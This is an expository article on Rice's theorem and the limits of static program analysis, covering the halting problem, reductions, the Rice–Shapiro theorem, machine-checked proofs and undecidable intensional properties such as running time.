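# Rice's theorem and the limits of static program analysis

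## Programs, the functions they compute, and the halting problem

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the study of which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published it in 1953. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, so long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem limits what software tools can determine about other software, and people also cite it in arguments about whether anyone can verify an artificial intelligence system. Its short proof relies on treating a program as the function it computes, and on the older result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops.

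### What a program computes

A program is a finite text that specifies, step by step, what a computer does with an input. On any input, the computer either finishes and delivers an output or runs forever.

Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) gave the standard mathematical model of computation. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. For each state and each symbol it can read, a finite table lists the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. Because the table is finite, one can write it as a string of symbols, then order and number all such strings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computability and Complexity* (2004) numbers all programs this way.

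A program's function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that it computes. This function is partial, meaning that it may have no value for some inputs, namely those on which the program runs forever. A program that never stops on any input computes the function with no values. Very different programs can compute the same function. For example, one program may sort a list by swapping neighbours until everything is in order, and another by splitting the list, sorting the halves and merging them. Both give the same result on every list, so they have the same function, although one is much slower.

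A program is a text, so another program can take it as input, as compilers do. Turing's paper describes a "universal computing machine", which takes the table of any other machine together with an input and does what that machine would do with the input. A program can also take its own text as input. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own source code.

A programming language or machine is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can compute everything any computer program can. Python is Turing-complete. A language in which every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts is not, because every program in it stops and it cannot compute some computable functions. In the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church, Emil Post and others each proposed a definition of "computable", and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. This equivalence supports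 the Church–Turing thesis, which mathematicians universally accept, that a Turing machine can compute whatever a step-by-step method can. Given the thesis, a proof that no Turing machine can do a certain task applies to every programming language.

### Reading a program and running it

There are two basic ways to find out what a program does. Testing means running it on chosen inputs and looking at the results. Static analysis means reasoning from its text without running it. A test shows what happens only on the input tried, and the number of untested inputs is usually enormous. A program that reads two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Static analysis aims at claims about all of them, such as "this program never divides by zero". The lecture notes *The Halting Problem* give the example of a loop that never ends because someone typed ≤ instead of ≥, an error a programmer would like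 such a tool to catch.

Aravind Machiry's *Undecidability of Program Properties* defines the strictest form of the ideal analysis, which must take any program and any property and return, in finite time, "true" if the program has the property and "false" if it does not.

One has reason to doubt that such a tool could exist as soon as one writes mathematics down as code. Take a program that searches systematically for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and that stops if it finds one. For more than three centuries nobody could tell whether this program would ever stop. Since Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, everybody knows that it won't. Machiry has a similar example in a few lines of C: the program reads three numbers and crashes if a³ + b³ = c³, with a check meant to screen out the trivial solutions.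 Certifying that it never crashes would amount to proving Fermat's claim for cubes. (The check screens out only 0, 0, 0, so the program does in fact crash, on 0, 1, 1, which rather advertises the need for analysers.)

Another of Machiry's examples halves a number if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. Every starting number that anyone had tried led to 1, but when Machiry wrote, nobody had proved that all of them do. A tool that always determined correctly whether a program stops would have settled the question in one run. Machiry concludes informally that programmers can't have the analyser they want without also acquiring "mathematical superpowers". This suggests that such an analyser is impossible but doesn't prove it, since many hard mathematical problems have eventually been solved.

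### Decidable and semi-decidable

Making the hint precise requires two definitions. Both concern questions with infinitely many instances, such as "is n prime?", which has one instance for each number n.

A question is decidable if a single procedure stops with the correct yes-or-no answer for every instance. The question of whether a whole number greater than 1 is prime is decidable, since one can try dividing it by every smaller number greater than 1.

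A question is semi-decidable if some procedure confirms every yes in finite time but may run forever when the answer is no. For example, whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers is semi-decidable. Trying all the candidates in order of size will eventually find a solution if one exists, but otherwise the search runs forever without establishing that there is none.

A question is decidable if one procedure confirms every yes answer and another confirms every no answer. Alternating between the two procedures, one step at a time, settles the question because one of them must eventually finish.

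### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No procedure decides it, and the proof is by contradiction.

Suppose that some program H does decide it. H takes the text of a program P and an input x, always stops, and returns "yes" if P stops on x and "no" if P runs forever on x. Using H as a component, write a new program D, which takes the text of a program as its input:

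```
D(P):
    if H(P, P) returns "yes":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out whether P stops when run on its own text. D runs forever if P stops, and stops otherwise.

D is itself a program with a text, so one can run D on its own text. Suppose D stops on that input. Then H(D, D) returns "yes", because H is always right, and D goes into its endless loop, so it does not stop. Suppose instead that D runs forever on its own text. Then H(D, D) returns "no", and D stops at once. Both cases are contradictory. Apart from H, D is a program we can certainly write, since it only copies its input, calls a component and contains an endless loop, so H cannot exist.

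The argument does not depend on how H works, so it applies to any program claimed to be a halting decider. Given such a program, anyone can write the matching D in a few lines, and on the pair (D, D) the claimed decider will either return the wrong answer or never return one. Adding a special rule for that D produces a new decider, for which a new D can be written in the same way.

The proof also depends on D's endless loop. In the restricted language where every loop fixes its number of repetitions in advance, nobody can write D, and halting is decidable because every program halts. The theorem also doesn't apply in principle to real computers, because their memory is finite, but deciding whether their programs halt usually takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

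Textbooks generally credit the result to Turing. Joel David Hamkins and Theodor Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor this proof in his 1936 paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and the paper never uses the word "halt". He proved that no procedure can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, and this problem and the halting problem translate easily into each other. Hamkins and Nenu find the familiar self-referential argument in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis, but they still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit. Boyer and Moore (1982) had a computer program check the proof for programs in a version of the language LISP. They believed this was the first machine-checked proof that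 a problem is undecidable.

Halting is nonetheless semi-decidable. If P halts on x, simulating P on x will eventually confirm it. Simulation cannot confirm that P runs forever, since a program that has run for a year may still stop later. No procedure can confirm every case of running forever, because running such a procedure alongside the simulation would decide the halting problem.

Hamkins and Nenu explain more exactly which endless runs are hard to recognise. Some are easy. If a machine returns to the same state, with the same tape and head position, it will loop forever, and an observer who records every configuration will notice the repeat. The hard cases are runs that neither stop nor repeat a configuration, such as an unsuccessful search through larger and larger numbers.

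### From one undecidable problem to others

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, reduction can show that many others are too. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If such a procedure exists, anyone who could decide B could also decide A, so if A is undecidable, B is too. To prove that B is undecidable, one therefore reduces a known undecidable problem to B, not B to the known problem.

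Machiry's example is program equivalence, the question of whether two programs compute the same function. A programmer who has made a program faster would want to know that it still gives the same results. Deciding whether a program M stops on input x reduces to deciding whether two small programs are equivalent. The first ignores its input and returns 1. The second ignores its input, runs M on x, discards the result, and returns 1. If M stops on x, both programs return 1 on every input, so they are equivalent. If M runs forever on x, the second program never returns, so they are not equivalent. A decider for equivalence would therefore decide halting, so no such decider exists.

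We write the text of the second program and give it to the supposed decider without running the program. Writing the text is quick whatever M does. The same construction shows that no algorithm can decide whether a program stops on all its inputs, because the second program stops on all of them exactly when M stops on x.

A third reduction concerns reading past the end of an array, a common and dangerous bug. Machiry's program creates an array with one entry, runs M on x, and then reads an entry that does not exist. It commits the error exactly when M halts on x, provided M makes no such error itself, which one can ensure by running M inside an interpreter that checks every access. Each of these properties needs its own small construction, but for properties of the function a program computes, Rice's theorem replaces them with a single general construction.

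### What decidable questions cost

Many decidable questions still can't be answered in practice, because every known procedure for them takes too long. Complexity theory classifies decidable problems by how their worst-case time or memory requirements grow with the size of the input.

P, the lowest of the classes that matter here, contains the problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for an input of length n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Testing whether a number is prime is in P. NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time, even if the proof takes much longer to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw, which may take ages to assemble but only a glance to check. A standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the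 problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula true, where the formula consists of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that its proofs may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Each class contains the ones before it.

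A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it by a polynomial-time translation, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it. The complete problems are thus the hardest in their class, and a fast procedure for one would give a fast procedure for all the others in the class. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* describes a restricted version of the halting problem that is also NP-complete. In this version, we are given a machine that may branch at each step, an input and a time limit, and must decide whether some branch accepts the input within the limit. The limit must be written as a row of marks, one for each step. If it is written in ordinary digits instead, a limit of a billion steps takes up only ten characters, and the problem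 becomes NEXPTIME-complete.

How much a completeness result proves depends on the class. Mathematicians have used a descendant of the argument about D to prove that NEXPTIME is strictly larger than NP and EXPSPACE strictly larger than PSPACE. A NEXPTIME-complete problem therefore provably has no polynomial-time procedure. For NP-complete problems, the same conclusion depends on P and NP being different, which nearly all specialists believe but which was still unproved in November 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* on the blog Computational Complexity.

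Until recently, many researchers assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It says that the time needed to solve SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, even when every clause is short. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a slightly faster algorithm, as Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity. The result does not settle P versus NP, and it has no practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

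These are all worst-case results. They mean that every fast procedure fails on some instances, but they don't show that the instances people meet in practice are hard. Fortnow observed in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), also on Computational Complexity, that good tools now solve many practical instances of SAT and other NP-complete problems, so a proof of NP-completeness is no longer a reason to give up.

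## Rice's theorem and its proof

The halting problem reduces to deciding whether two programs are equivalent, whether a program stops on every input, and whether a program reads past the end of an array. All three reductions put "run M on x" in front of other code, so that the other code runs only if M stops on x. Rice's theorem generalizes this construction to every nontrivial property of the function a program computes.

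### The statement

Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write φₑ for the partial function that program number e computes. Let F be any set of computable partial functions, for example those that never take the value 7. The index set of F is the set of all numbers e for which φₑ belongs to F. It picks out the programs whose function is in F. Rice's theorem is then:

> The index set of F is decidable only if F is empty or F contains every computable partial function.

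The two exceptions are easy to decide. A procedure that always returns "no" is correct if F is empty, and one that always returns "yes" is correct if F contains everything.

People more often state the theorem as "every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable". A property is semantic if any two programs that compute the same function both have it or both lack it. "Outputs 7 on some input" is semantic, but "is shorter than a hundred lines" is not, because anyone can lengthen a program without changing the function it computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* suggests adding a number to a value and then subtracting it. Any number will do, so each computable function has infinitely many programs, and an index set must contain all of them or none.

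*On the Semantics of Intensionality* (Kavvos, 2016) distinguishes viewing a program as a black box from viewing it as a white box, whose internal workings are open to inspection. A semantic property concerns the program as a black box. The supposed decider has the white-box view, since it receives the program's full text and may examine it in any way, but Rice's theorem shows that even so, no such decider exists.

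A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Almost any property of a program's function that is worth asking about meets this weak requirement.

### Proof by reduction from the halting problem

Suppose R decides some non-trivial semantic property, which means that, given the text of any program, R stops and correctly returns "yes" or "no". Let `loop` be the program that runs forever on every input. The proof has two cases, depending on whether `loop` has the property.

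Suppose first that `loop` lacks the property. Since the property is non-trivial, some program has it. Choose one and call it G. Now take any program M and any input x, and write the text of a new program T:

```
T(y):
    run M on x and discard the result
    return G(y)
```

M and x are fixed parts of T's text, and y is T's own input. If M stops on x, T then does whatever G does with y, including running forever where G does, so T computes the same function as G and has the property. If M runs forever on x, T never reaches its second line, so it computes the same function as `loop` and lacks the property.

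R therefore returns "yes" on the text of T exactly when M stops on x. Writing T takes a finite time and R always stops, so we have a procedure that decides the halting problem. No such procedure exists, so R does not exist.

Suppose instead that `loop` has the property. Choose G from the programs that lack it and build T in the same way. T lacks the property if M stops on x and has it otherwise, so R returns "no" exactly when M stops on x. Again R would decide the halting problem. Running R on `loop` would show which case applies.

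Non-triviality guarantees that a suitable G exists. The property must be semantic because T's text differs from the texts of G and `loop`, so we can infer whether T has the property only from the function it shares with one of them. If the property were "is shorter than a hundred lines", we could not tell from T's length whether M stops.

The proof also assumes that a procedure can construct T from M and x. This follows from Stephen Kleene's s-m-n theorem. Given a program with several inputs and values for some of them, a procedure can construct a new program with those values built in, much as a programmer can replace an input with a constant in the source code.

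### An example: "never outputs 7"

Take the property of never outputting 7, on any input. It is semantic, because it depends only on which outputs go with which inputs. It is non-trivial, because `loop` has it and a program that always returns 7 lacks it. Since `loop` has the property, the second case applies, and the always-7 program can serve as G. If `never_outputs_7` decided the property, the following would decide the halting problem:

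```
halts(M, x):
    write the text of this program T:
        T(y):
            run M on x and discard the result
            return 7
    if never_outputs_7(T) returns "yes":
        return "no"
    otherwise:
        return "yes"
```

If M is a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, then T is only a few lines long and contains the instruction "return 7". It never outputs 7, but only because Fermat's last theorem is true. To certify T, `never_outputs_7` would somehow have to establish that the theorem is true.

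The same construction applies to correctness. Suppose we want a tool that decides whether a program correctly adds any two numbers. Let G be a correct adding program, and let T run M on x and then run G on its own input. Because G is correct, T is a correct adder exactly when M stops on x.

### Proof by self-reference

Yannick Forster's *Parametric Church's Thesis* (2021) notes that the literature contains two strategies for proving Rice's theorem. One is a reduction like the one above. The other uses Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938, which implies that a program can obtain its own text and compute with it. Given this, the proof for "never outputs 7" is very short. Write the program

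```
S(y):
    let s be the text of S
    if never_outputs_7(s) returns "yes":
        return 7
    otherwise:
        loop forever
```

If the decider returns "yes" for S, S outputs 7 on every input, so the answer is wrong. If it returns "no", S never outputs anything, so the answer is wrong again. For any non-trivial semantic property, some program A has it and some program B lacks it, so S can be built to behave like B after a "yes" and like A after a "no". Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) use the same method to show that no procedure decides whether a Turing machine accepts the string 01.

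This proof needs no separate cases for `loop` and doesn't rely on the halting problem. It does rely on the line "let s be the text of S", which seems to require S to contain a copy of itself. The recursion theorem shows how to avoid that.

Let Q be any program with two inputs, a program text and an ordinary input y. We want a program S that does on y what Q does on the text of S and y. First write a procedure called `self`. It takes the text of a two-input program p and writes a one-input program which, on input y, runs p on p's own text and y. By the s-m-n theorem this is only a matter of filling in a blank. Next, let E be the two-input program that runs Q on `self(p)` and y when its own inputs are p and y. Finally, let S be `self(E)`. Then

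S(y) = E(E, y) = Q(self(E), y) = Q(S, y).

The first step uses the definition of `self`, and the second uses the definition of E. The last step holds because `self(E)` is S. If Q returns its first input, S is a program that prints its own text. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the logician Robert Soare, who calls the standard proof "very short but mysterious".

The recursion theorem also shows that "stops when run on its own text" is not a semantic property, although it is undecidable. By the theorem, some program stops on exactly one input, its own text. If we add useless arithmetic to that program, the new program computes the same function but has a different text, so it runs forever on its own text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly lists this property among its examples of index sets.

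### What a procedure can confirm

Rice's theorem does not determine whether a non-trivial semantic property can be semi-decidable. The Rice–Shapiro theorem, named after Rice and Norman Shapiro, limits which of these properties can be.

A function g is a finite part of a function f if g is defined on only finitely many inputs and agrees with f on all of them. The function defined on no inputs is a finite part of every function. The theorem is that if a semantic property is semi-decidable, then a computable partial function f has the property if and only if some finite part of f has it.

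Both directions follow from the fact that no procedure can confirm every case in which a program M runs forever on an input x. Suppose first that f has the property but none of its finite parts does. Write this program, whose inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on:

```
T(z):
    run M on x for z steps
    if M has stopped by then:
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        return f(z)
```

If M never stops, T computes f and has the property. If M stops after k steps, T can return values only for z below k, so it computes a finite part of f and lacks the property. A procedure that could always confirm the property could therefore always confirm that M runs forever, and no such procedure exists.

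Suppose that a finite part g has the property but f lacks it. Let T look up its input z in the finite table for g and return the value if z is there. Otherwise, T runs M on x and returns f(z) if M stops. T therefore computes g if M runs forever and f if M stops, so confirming that T has the property would again confirm that M runs forever.

"Outputs 7 on some input" passes this test, because a single input with output 7 confirms the property whatever the program does on other inputs. We can search for such an input by running the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If the program outputs 7 on any input, some round will reach it. Running the program to completion on each input in turn could fail, because it might run forever on one input and output 7 on the next.

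The property "never outputs 7" is not semi-decidable. The function with no values never outputs 7, and it is a finite part of every function. If the property were semi-decidable, it would carry over from that part to every function, including the one that always returns 7. However long a program has run without outputting 7, it might still output 7 later.

For some properties neither answer is confirmable:

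| Property | Can a procedure confirm every yes? | Can a procedure confirm every no? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 7 on some input | Yes, by finding the output | No |
| Never outputs 7 | No | Yes, by finding the output |
| Stops on every input | No, since no finite part has values everywhere | No, since `loop` already fails to stop |
| Adds any two numbers correctly | No, since no finite part covers all pairs | No, since `loop` is already not a correct adder |

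For the last row, a program can fail by returning a wrong sum, which is easy to exhibit. It can also fail by running forever on some pair of numbers, and no procedure can confirm every failure of that kind.

Rice's theorem itself follows because if a property is decidable, both it and its negation are semi-decidable. The function that is undefined on every input has either the property or its negation. Since that function is a finite part of every function, every other function has the same one, so the property is trivial.

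If a procedure can read program texts and confirm exactly the programs that have a certain semantic property, then another procedure can, in principle, do the same by running the programs without reading their texts. It runs a program on more and more inputs, records the results in a table, and applies the original procedure to a small program that only looks up results in that table. If the program has the property, some finite table has it too, and the original procedure will confirm that table. The converse half of the theorem ensures that the new procedure never confirms wrongly. The argument does not apply to analysers that confirm only some of the programs with a property, as practical analysers do.

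A semi-decidable property must have a suitable finite part, but having one is not sufficient. An example is the property "stops on at least one input that is the text of a program that runs forever on itself". One such input is enough to give a function the property, but no procedure can in general confirm that an input is of that kind. Rice's original paper, *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), gives the missing condition under the name "key array", a list of finite sets that a procedure can generate. Given such a list, we can run all programs in parallel and confirm each one whose outputs come to include every member of a set on the list. Rice correctly conjectured that every semi-decidable property of the sets programs generate arises in this way.

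### Rice's paper and the machine-checked proofs

Rice (1920–2003) proved his theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University, supervised by Paul Rosenbloom. He presented the results to the American Mathematical Society that December, and the society's *Transactions* published them in March 1953. He taught at the University of New Hampshire and later worked for Computer Sciences Corporation in California.

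The paper is about sets of numbers that a program can list, and does not mention software. Rice treats two programs as equivalent if they list the same set. He first showed that if a semi-decidable property holds of at least one such set, it holds of some finite set. He then showed that it also holds of every listable set that contains the finite one, and therefore of the set of all numbers. A non-trivial property and its negation cannot both hold of that set, so they cannot both be semi-decidable. This argument reverses the short one above, using the set of all numbers in place of the function with no values.

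Rice took the result to mean that no effective general method can extract from a program "any information about the set" that it lists. He added that special methods would exist for particular functions. He also proved that the situation is no better if we consider only programs that always stop.

Computers have since checked proofs of the theorem several times. Michael Norrish proved it in HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that verifies each step of a formal proof). Forster and Smolka (2018), in *Call-by-Value Lambda Calculus as a Model of Computation in Coq*, proved it for a minimal programming language as part of a development of fewer than 2,000 lines. Their proof is constructive, meaning it never assumes that a statement is either true or false without a method for finding out which. *Parametric Church's Thesis* later gave proofs using both strategies, in a framework that takes the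 existence of a universal interpreter as an axiom instead of building one.

Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, took another route, using the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Work completed in 1970 showed that no such procedure exists.

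Let A be a program that has the property in question and B a program that lacks it. For any polynomial equation, we can write two new programs that each start by ignoring their input and searching for a solution to the equation. If the search finds one, the first program then behaves like A and the second like B. So if the equation has a solution, a decider for the property must return "yes" for the first program and "no" for the second. If the equation has no solution, both programs run forever on every input, so they compute the same function and the decider must return the same answer for both. Comparing the two answers would therefore decide whether the equation has a solution.

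Using two programs avoids having to determine whether `loop` has the property. Brossard overstates the problem with the usual case split by presenting it as a step that constructive logic forbids, since running the supposed decider on `loop` would settle constructively which case holds. Forster and Smolka gave an earlier constructive proof, so only the pair of programs and the starting point are new in Brossard's.

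Brossard then obtains the undecidability of the halting problem as a special case of Rice's theorem, because "stops on input 0" is a non-trivial semantic property. This reverses the textbook order, but the Rocq proof still depends on the undecidability of the halting problem. It imports the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem from an existing library, which derives it by encoding the halting problem in equations.

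## Which properties the theorem covers

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties. A property fails the test for being semantic if two programs compute the same function but only one has the property. Such a property is intensional, meaning that it depends on how a program computes. An intensional property may still be undecidable, but showing this takes a separate proof. The table applies the test to seven properties of programs in a Turing-complete language.

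| Property | Semantic? | Does Rice's theorem apply? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a loop | No | No | Yes, by reading the text |
| Is under 100 lines long | No | No | Yes, by counting |
| Halts within 1,000 steps on this input | No | No | Yes, by running it for 1,000 steps |
| Sorts its input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs in n log n time | No | No | No |
| Variable x is never zero at line 12 | No | No | No |
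| Computes the answer by way of a lookup table | No | No | Depends on the definition |

### Loops, lines and step limits

A tool can tell whether a program contains a loop by reading its text. Whether the program ever enters a particular loop is undecidable, because one can put "run M on x" in front of that loop, and the program then enters it exactly when M halts on x.

A tool can check whether a program is under 100 lines by counting them. Whether the program could be rewritten in under 100 lines is a semantic property, because it depends only on whether some program that short computes the same function. If a line can hold at most 80 characters, only finitely many programs are under 100 lines, and they compute finitely many functions, so the property is non-trivial. By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide this for every program.

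Halting within 1,000 steps is intensional because adding 1,000 idle steps to a program removes the property without changing the function the program computes. The property can be decided by running the program for 1,000 steps and checking whether it has stopped. Lecture slides from MIT describe this check for any fixed number of steps. For Turing machines, even "halts within 1,000 steps on every input" is decidable. The machine moves one square per step, so it cannot read beyond the first 1,000 symbols, and testing all inputs up to that length is enough. With two symbols there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, so the procedure is impractical. Without the step limit, "halts on this input" is semantic, and deciding it is the halting problem.

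### Sorting and running time

A program sorts its input correctly exactly when it computes the sorting function, so this property is semantic and Rice's theorem applies. As with correct addition, no procedure can confirm that every correct program is correct, or that every incorrect one is incorrect.

"Runs in n log n time" means that on a list of length n the program takes at most some constant multiple of n log n steps. Sorting by merging has this property. Sorting by swapping neighbours lacks it, because the number of steps grows like n². Both compute the same function, so the property is intensional. It is undecidable all the same, as this program shows:

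```
T(y):
    let n be the length of y
    run M on x for n steps
    if M has stopped by then:
        waste n² steps
    stop
```

If M runs forever on x, T never wastes any steps, and simulating n steps of M takes well under n² steps. If M stops after k steps, T wastes n² steps on every input of length k or more, and n² eventually exceeds any multiple of n log n. Deciding whether T runs in n log n time would therefore decide whether M stops on x. T computes the same function in both cases, so it has the same semantic properties in both.

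The dissertation *Verifying Time Complexity of Turing Machines* considers whether an algorithm can verify that a given one-tape Turing machine takes at most T(n) steps on inputs of length n. No algorithm can do this if T(n) is always at least n + 1 and grows at least as fast as n log n. For well-behaved limits that grow more slowly than n log n, an algorithm exists. A one-tape machine that keeps to such a limit doesn't have time to count steps while simulating another machine, so the construction above fails.

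With several tapes, a limit can be verified only if T(n) is less than n + 1 for some n. On inputs of that length, a machine that meets the limit must stop before it can detect the end of the input. It therefore stops just as early on every longer input that begins with the same n symbols, so finitely many trials are enough to check the limit. A limit of 1,000 steps can be verified this way, but a limit of 2n steps cannot, unless n = 0 counts as a length.

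### Variables and lookup tables

Lecture notes from Georgia Tech list typical questions for static analysis, such as whether two variables are equal at a given point in a program, or whether a pointer can be null there. A similar question is whether a variable x is never zero at line 12, which matters to a programmer about to divide by x. This property is intensional, since another program that computes the same function may have no variable x. It is also undecidable. Given a program M and an input, we can build a program that sets x to 1, runs M on that input without touching x, sets x to 0, and then reaches line 12. The variable is zero at line 12 exactly when M halts, so deciding the property would solve the halting problem.

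The question remains undecidable even in a very limited language. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice Theorems for Abstract Program Semantics*, studied programs that can only set a variable to zero, copy it or add one to it, and that can test whether two values are equal but not whether they differ. When such a program has several possible next steps, it explores all of them. It can detect that x and y differ by starting a new variable z at x + 1 or y + 1, adding one repeatedly, and continuing once z equals x or y. If x < y, for example, the count from x + 1 reaches y. If x = y, neither count reaches the common value. This makes the language Turing-complete, and Baldan and colleagues concluded that no procedure can decide any non-trivial condition on the variables' values at a chosen point. Markus Müller-Olm and Helmut Seidl had already proved this for linear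 equations between variables. If the language has no tests, an algorithm that Michael Karr published in 1976 finds all the linear equations that hold at each point.

Whether it is decidable that a program "computes the answer by way of a lookup table" depends on what the phrase means. If it means that the program's text consists of a table and one instruction to look up the input, we can decide it by reading the text. If it means that the program takes an answer from a table on at least one input, it is undecidable, because a program can run an arbitrary machine M on an input x and consult the table only if M halts. The phrase can also mean that some finite lookup table would give the same results as the program, with no answer for inputs the table does not list. Rice's theorem applies to this semantic property, which a program has if it halts on only finitely many inputs.

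### Programs that share a function and a cost

Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on the function a program computes, so running time needed the separate construction above. Complexity theory also usually classifies functions rather than programs, and a function belongs to a class if some program computes it within the time limit. The property "computes a function that some program computes in n log n time" is therefore semantic, and even a slow sorting program has it.

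In 2008 Andrea Asperti grouped programs by both the function they compute and the rate at which their running time grows. He called a set of programs a complexity clique if it contains the whole group of each of its members. For example, the programs that sort in n log n time form a clique, and so do all the programs that run in n log n time. He proved, under some assumptions about the machine, that every non-trivial clique is undecidable.

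One assumption of the theorem on cliques is that the machine has an interpreter that slows each program by at most a constant factor, which may differ between programs. Baldan and colleagues accept that one-tape Turing machines have such an interpreter, though they call this folklore and give no reference. Machines with several tapes seem not to have one. The theorem on cliques therefore depends on the model of computation, while the direct construction with T needs only a reasonably efficient simulation.

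### Sets that are only partly semantic

Jean-Yves Moyen and Jakob Grue Simonsen showed in 2019 that a version of Rice's theorem holds for some sets of programs that are not entirely semantic. They call a set partially extensional if it contains every program for at least one function. Such a set is undecidable if it also contains no program for some other function, even if it includes only some of the programs for a third.

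The proof by self-reference in the last section already establishes this, because it assumes only that the set contains every program that computes f and none that computes g.

Suppose a company wants a filter that always gives an answer and never rejects a correct sorting program, though it may accept some incorrect ones. The programs it accepts form a decidable set that contains every program for the sorting function. By the theorem, this set must also contain at least one program for every other computable partial function, including the one that is undefined on every input. It must in fact contain infinitely many for each. If it contained only finitely many programs for some function g, the filter could be changed to reject those too, and it would then accept every sorting program and no program for g, which the theorem rules out.

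Moyen and Simonsen also allow other groupings of programs. They require that, for any two programs a and b, a procedure can turn each instance of some problem into a program in a's group or b's group, and that no decidable set separates the instances sent to one group from those sent to the other. "Run M on x, then behave like G" does this for G and `loop`. Baldan and colleagues later proved that the condition is exact, since for any grouping that fails it, some decidable set contains one whole group and misses another.

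### Other descriptions of behaviour

Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, replaced running time with almost any description of what a program does. An abstract semantics, in their sense, assigns each program a description of its behaviour on each input, with a rule for when two descriptions count as the same. The description might be the output, the growth of the running time, or whether some relation holds between the variables at the end of the run. Their theorem requires two conditions:

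- Fixing an input preserves the semantics. Given a program with several inputs, a procedure can write a new program with some of the inputs built in, and the new program's description matches the old one's on those inputs. This must hold even if the new program has to compute the built-in value first by running another program.
- A faithful interpreter exists. This is a single program that takes the text of any program and an input, and whose description matches that of the program it is interpreting.

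These conditions are versions of the s-m-n theorem and of Turing's universal machine that also preserve the description. Baldan and colleagues used them to derive a version of Kleene's recursion theorem, which states that any procedure for rewriting programs leaves the description of at least one program unchanged. So no procedure can change the growth rate of every program's running time, even if it also changes what the programs compute.

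Under their version of Rice's theorem, no procedure decides a set that contains P and everything equivalent to P, but neither Q nor anything equivalent to Q. Two programs are equivalent if their descriptions count as the same. Suppose a procedure did decide such a set. Then we could rewrite every program in the set as Q and every other program as P. Some program is equivalent to its own rewriting. If that program is in the set, it is equivalent to Q and so cannot be in the set. If it is outside the set, it is equivalent to P and so must be in it. Both cases are contradictions, so no such procedure exists.

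A decidable over-approximation of a behaviour, meaning a decidable set that contains every program with that behaviour, must therefore include infinitely many false positives, with at least one from every group of equivalent programs that lack the behaviour. Suppose a verifier always gives an answer and certifies only programs that take at least on the order of n³ steps. The programs it refuses form a decidable set that includes every constant-time program, so the set must also include some programs of every growth rate, even exponential ones. A refusal alone doesn't rule out any growth rate for the program's running time.

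Baldan and colleagues also give an example that does not meet the conditions. In it, the description is the number of different variables that a program accesses on a given input. This number is always defined, even for a program that runs forever, because the program's text names only finitely many variables. The first condition fails because it also covers built-in values that take forever to compute, and for those it requires the description to be undefined.

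The failure does not make questions about variables decidable. For any program M and input x, we can write a program that accesses all of M's variables, runs M on x, and then accesses one new variable. This program accesses every variable it names exactly when M stops on x, so "accesses every variable it names" is undecidable. Exact running times are also hard to fit into the framework. Baldan and colleagues say their method can hardly handle the property "stops after exactly n² + 2 steps", though they do not prove that it cannot.

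### Languages in which every program halts

All these theorems are about Turing-complete languages. Rice's theorem does not hold for LOOP programs, in which every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts. These programs compute the primitive recursive functions. The property "returns 0 on input 0" is semantic and non-trivial, but we can decide it for any LOOP program by running the program on input 0, because it always stops.

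The proof fails because "run M on x" cannot be written as a LOOP program for an arbitrary M. No LOOP program can interpret all LOOP programs either. If one could, another LOOP program could take a program's text, interpret that program on its own text, and add 1 to the result. Given its own text, this second program would have to return one more than it returns, which is impossible.

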